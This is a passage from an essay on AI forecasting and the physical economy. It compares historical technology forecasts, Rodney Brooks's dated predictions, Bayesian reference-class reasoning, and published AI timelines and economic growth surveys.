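Drugs designed with AI fit this pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a biological target and a molecule for treating a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate ready for formal safety tests after about 18 months. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The company published these results in 2025, more than four years after it chose the candidate. AI may help more by choosing drugs that succeed. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules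 passed their first trials, well above the usual rate. In second-stage trials the rate was about 40 percent, which is typical, but the sample was only ten molecules. Fewer failures would mean more new drugs from the same number of trials, though each trial would take as long as before.

In some sciences, computation can replace experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins by 2022, while laboratories had taken half a century to work out roughly 190,000. AlphaFold depended on those laboratory results for its training. No comparable record exists of what thousands of untested drugs do in the human body over ten years, so a model can't yet replace clinical trials in the same way.

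Approval does not guarantee use, either. Jones attributed the growing number of radiologists to the tasks they do besides reading scans. In slides based on his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan suggests that this explanation may be incomplete, because nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI. If he is right about reading scans alone, hospitals are slow to change for reasons that better models won't remove.

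### Which delays AI could shorten

The cases contain several kinds of delay, and AI that did the engineering, planning and paperwork would shorten some much more than others.

| Delay | Length so far | Effect of AI engineering, planning and paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how to use electric motors in factories | About 20 years | Much shorter |
| Replacing sound factories | Another 20 years or so | Shorter only if new factories are much cheaper to run |
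| Making cars safe without a driver in one suburb | 11 years, from 2009 to 2020 | Shorter, but cars still need practice in traffic |
| Getting permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | Up to a year and a half | Faster applications, but officials still decide |
| Building a robot factory | 6–12 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | Somewhat shorter, mainly in the West |
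| Testing a successful drug in people | About 9 years | Perhaps half, with follow-up taking most of the rest |

Factory construction in China suggests how much time better planning could save. Western companies can buy the same machines, so much of the extra year they need probably comes from permits, coordination and contractors who rarely build anything similar. AI could help with all three. It would do less to cut China's construction time below six months, unless robots can pour foundations and calibrate equipment faster than human workers.

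AI may not speed up permitting. It can write a permit application in minutes, but when every applicant uses it, the officials who read the applications may fall further behind. Opponents can also use AI to write objections and lawsuits. Delays will shrink only if agencies let AI do much of the checking too, or if politicians change what the rules require.

Companies can also shorten the total time by starting one step before finishing the previous one. A robot maker confident of success could build its factories while developers were still training the robot, so the months of construction in Epoch's scenario would add no delay. The risk is that the robot comes late, as driverless cars did after Waymo made its deal for 62,000 minivans.

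## How much past technology should move a forecast

Famous failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail, because they are famous for failing. Waymo's deal for 62,000 minivans was one of many plans that assumed a technology would be ready sooner than it was. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter", and inventors have been promising flying cars for about a century. Some people expect AI to disappoint in the same way, but measuring how often forecasts fail requires taking a whole list of forecasts made at one time and counting how many came true.

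### A list from 1967

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better as accurate. About 45 percent of all the forecasts met that standard, including about 80 percent of those in computing and communications but fewer than half in every other field.

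The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communications, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because costs kept falling. Cheaper computing let more people invent things with it, and their inventions helped bring costs down further.

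In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) points out several weaknesses in the scoring. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to tell which forecasts were difficult. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were too vague to judge. The gap between fields may partly reflect easier questions about computing, since large companies already used computers in 1967. Overconfidence is easier to establish, because Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, about twice the share that came true.

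A list like this also omits whatever its makers failed to imagine. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. The usual advice to assume that technology will arrive late would therefore have made forecasts about electronics worse.

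Other reviews have also found that forecasters overestimated some technologies and underestimated others. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviews American forecasts since 1950. Factories adopted the internet much faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected, while the systems meant to link whole factories in the 1980s fell short of their expectations. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* concludes that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but names computers and mobile phones as exceptions.

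Forecasts about computing can still go badly wrong. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of forecasts, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge. They judged Kurzweil right about roughly half of the forecasts for 2009, but flatly wrong about more than half of those for 2019. Kurzweil rated his own 2009 forecasts 86 percent correct, which is a good reason to be wary of forecasters' assessments of their own accuracy.

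### A sceptic's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also scores his own predictions, but he is a sceptic and he gave dates. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He based the dates on how far each technology had already got. He assumed a technology was a very long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, and only a little closer if there was a prototype. If people already used some version of it on a large scale, he thought it might spread fairly soon. Electric cars and reusable rockets passed this test. The Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, did not, and the companies formed to build it have since closed.

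In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic". The table lists a selection of them, with outcomes up to mid-2026.

| Prediction made in January 2018 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Language models in 2023, though these are a form of deep learning |
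| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Brooks thinks not, though chatbots have saved facts from past conversations since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco from 2023, with remote human help |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | No convincing demonstration |
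| Electric cars at 30 percent of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5 percent in 2025 |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022–2026 | Both companies have paused their flights |

Brooks has done best on robots, his own field, where even his cautious dates have mostly proved too early. His record on language models is mixed. He correctly expected something big from 2023 onwards, based on already published research, but he says he had no idea it would be language models. He also expected that by 2020 the popular press would be writing that the era of deep learning was over.

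His forecast for driverless taxis looks about nine years too pessimistic. He disagrees, because people still advise Waymo's cars remotely and workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. This is a reasonable complaint about what companies promised, but most passengers would call the service a driverless taxi.

Many of the predictions are also easy to get right. "Not before 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks marked seven more predictions as settled, some up to 18 months early, which left 19 open. Those seven probably are settled, but a record made up largely of "not before" predictions is better evidence that the enthusiasts were wrong than that Brooks knows when things will happen. He also missed the very fast growth of one physical technology, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which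 had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks used slow progress in a physical technology, self-driving cars, to forecast AI. He reasoned that a machine with all human abilities could drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before cars can drive themselves everywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless-car project, expected that to take 30 to 50 years. Brooks's own date for AGI was 2200, which he later changed to 2300.

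Delays in self-driving cars are a reason to expect AGI later only if AGI has to include driving. Most AGI forecasts are about cognitive work done at a computer, where AI has advanced despite those delays, so the delays are better evidence about robots than about AI that writes software. By METR's measure, models can now do software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, while Waymo's cars still need help at some junctions.

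### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The forecaster starts from how often, or how quickly, those cases succeeded. This method is hard to apply to AI because AI fits several classes that lead to different forecasts.

AI belongs to several groups of technologies with different records. It is a kind of computing, whose costs fell for decades and whose progress many people underestimated. It is also a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries can use, like electricity, which worked well long before it raised productivity. And it is a promised revolution, like flying cars, the Hyperloop and fusion power, which have so far disappointed. AI itself disappointed in the 1970s and again around 1990, when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much.

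None of these classes is a fair sample. Economists call something a general-purpose technology only after it has succeeded, and people remember promised revolutions mainly when they fail. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks thinks that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called that the "this time is different" mistake. But he chose his own examples, and generative AI doesn't fit them neatly, since so many Americans were using it within two years, if only occasionally.

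Computing technology can also spread slowly. Engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. At the end of 2017, the new system still carried at most about a fifth of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks admits that his rules of thumb would have predicted universal use by about 2010.

Asking what separated the successes from the failures is more useful than arguing about which class AI belongs to. Albright pointed to steadily falling costs, and Brooks to a working version already in wide use. Language models have both. Nuclear power had working plants by the 1960s, but its costs rose in the United States, and flying cars met neither condition. Humanoid robots are getting cheaper but are not yet widely used for real work, so the comparison with failed promises is much stronger for them than for chatbots.

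### How far the analogy moves a forecast

Even a badly chosen reference class does little harm if the direct evidence is strong enough. Bayes' rule shows how much is enough. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80 percent means odds of 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the forecast is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong).

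One forecast is that by 2035 AI will be able to do nearly all of a software engineer's job at a competitive price. A forecaster who compares AI with computing might start at a probability of 80 percent, the success rate Albright found for forecasts in that field. One who compares it with slower fields might start at 40 percent, and one who compares it with flying cars might start at 10 percent. These starting points are only illustrative, since Albright's experts judged different forecasts, which covered 33 years.

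Suppose the direct evidence is one good year of test results. If such a year has a 60 percent chance of happening when the forecast is right and a 40 percent chance when it is wrong, the odds that the forecast is right rise by a factor of 1.5. A trend that has lasted for years on tasks very like the job might be stronger evidence. If the chance of seeing that trend is 80 percent when the forecast is right and 4 percent when it is wrong, the odds rise by a factor of 20. The forecaster who started at 40 percent would go from odds of 0.67 to 13.3, which is a chance of 93 percent.

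| Comparison | Starting chance | After weak evidence | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80 percent | 86 percent | 99 percent |
| Slower fields | 40 percent | 50 percent | 93 percent |
| Flying cars | 10 percent | 14 percent | 69 percent |

Comparing AI with slower fields instead of computing lowers the forecast by 36 points when the evidence is weak and by 6 points when it is strong.

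The actual evidence for software engineering is now fairly strong. It probably multiplies the odds by less than 20, because most of the tests have answers that a program can check, while much of an engineer's work can't be checked that way. Multiplying the odds by 5 would still raise the middle forecaster's probability from 40 percent to 77 percent.

Suppose the forecast is instead that robots will build most new American houses by 2040. Construction robots still do single tasks such as drilling ceilings, but we would expect that today whether the forecast was right or wrong. The factor is therefore close to one, and the evidence barely changes the probability that the analogy suggested. So the history of slow industries should count heavily in forecasts of AI's physical impact, and much less in forecasts of what AI will be able to do at a computer.

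A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice, by grouping AI with computing because AI's test results have risen steadily and then using those results again to adjust the forecast.

### What published forecasts assume about the physical world

Forecasters who agree about when capable AI will arrive can still disagree by decades about how long large physical changes will take to follow. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, has one of the shortest gaps, at about a year. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, governments then waive red tape in special economic zones, and by the end of 2028 the factories there make a million robots a month. That rate, 12 million a year, is higher than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Epoch AI thought plausible two years later, although the scenario's robots need not be humanoids and superhuman AI designs the factories.

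Scott Alexander explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if shortages of computing and delays in automation were both severe, AI and the economy would speed each other up gradually over decades. The AI 2027 scenario assumes that computing is a less severe limit, because better researchers can get more out of the same chips. AI could then become far more capable before it changes much outside the laboratory.

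Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have since revised their dates several times. Their main milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Newspapers treated these dates as a retreat, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the two had moved their medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

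In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier still. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. That estimate covers areas such as coding and revenue. It can't yet cover the robot factories because the scenario doesn't reach them until 2028.

These revised dates are for when AI reaches a given capability, and the three forecasters don't state how long the economy would then take to change. They also now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips. Lifland and Halstead correct for this by judgement, which shortens their estimate of the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. So in their forecasts, automating physical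 production mostly speeds up progress, whereas economists usually treat the physical world as a source of delay.

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee discuss the gap in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee wouldn't be surprised if, within ten years, AI had the mental abilities to keep itself going without people, but he thinks it would lack enough robot bodies. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, as she believes it did driverless cars. If she is right, the gap could be short, because thousands of existing robots would become useful as soon as the software was good enough. But the earlier evidence about touch and fingers suggests many of those robots would still be poor at delicate work.

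In Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), the gap depends on investment. More computing produces better AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing and machinery. Adjustment costs, the extra cost of building capital quickly rather than slowly, limit the pace. The basic model has no separate delay for winning permits or reorganising firms. Users can change the settings, so the model is better for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting how long the gap will last.

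*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth forecasts, which vary widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only 0.12 percentage points a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, expects growth of 5 percent a year until that happens, so on his view ordinary growth figures would not be reassuring.

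*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey, puts the gap at decades. It covered 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, the same as Tyler Cowen's. Yet the economists, on average, saw a 61 percent chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030. The moderate scenario included robots that wash dishes as quickly as people and taxis that drive themselves anywhere a person can.

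The survey also included a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Even if it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. At that rate output doubles every 20 years, compared with every two or three years in Binder's automated economy.

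In a summary with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the economists' reasons, which include slow adoption, an ageing population, geopolitical conflict and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Construction times can explain a slow start, but they can't by themselves explain slow growth twenty years after the robots work, because few of these projects take ten years. The economists must be relying on other obstacles, such as regulation or tasks that still need people. They may also not have taken the scenario's robots literally.

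The surveyed experts' 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent a year, with about a one in ten chance of faster growth. Karger and colleagues found that they disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected the same AI to have different effects, and less because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. The survey closed in February 2026, so it does not reflect improvements in AI since then. But if most of the disagreement is about effects, those improvements alone would not have settled it.
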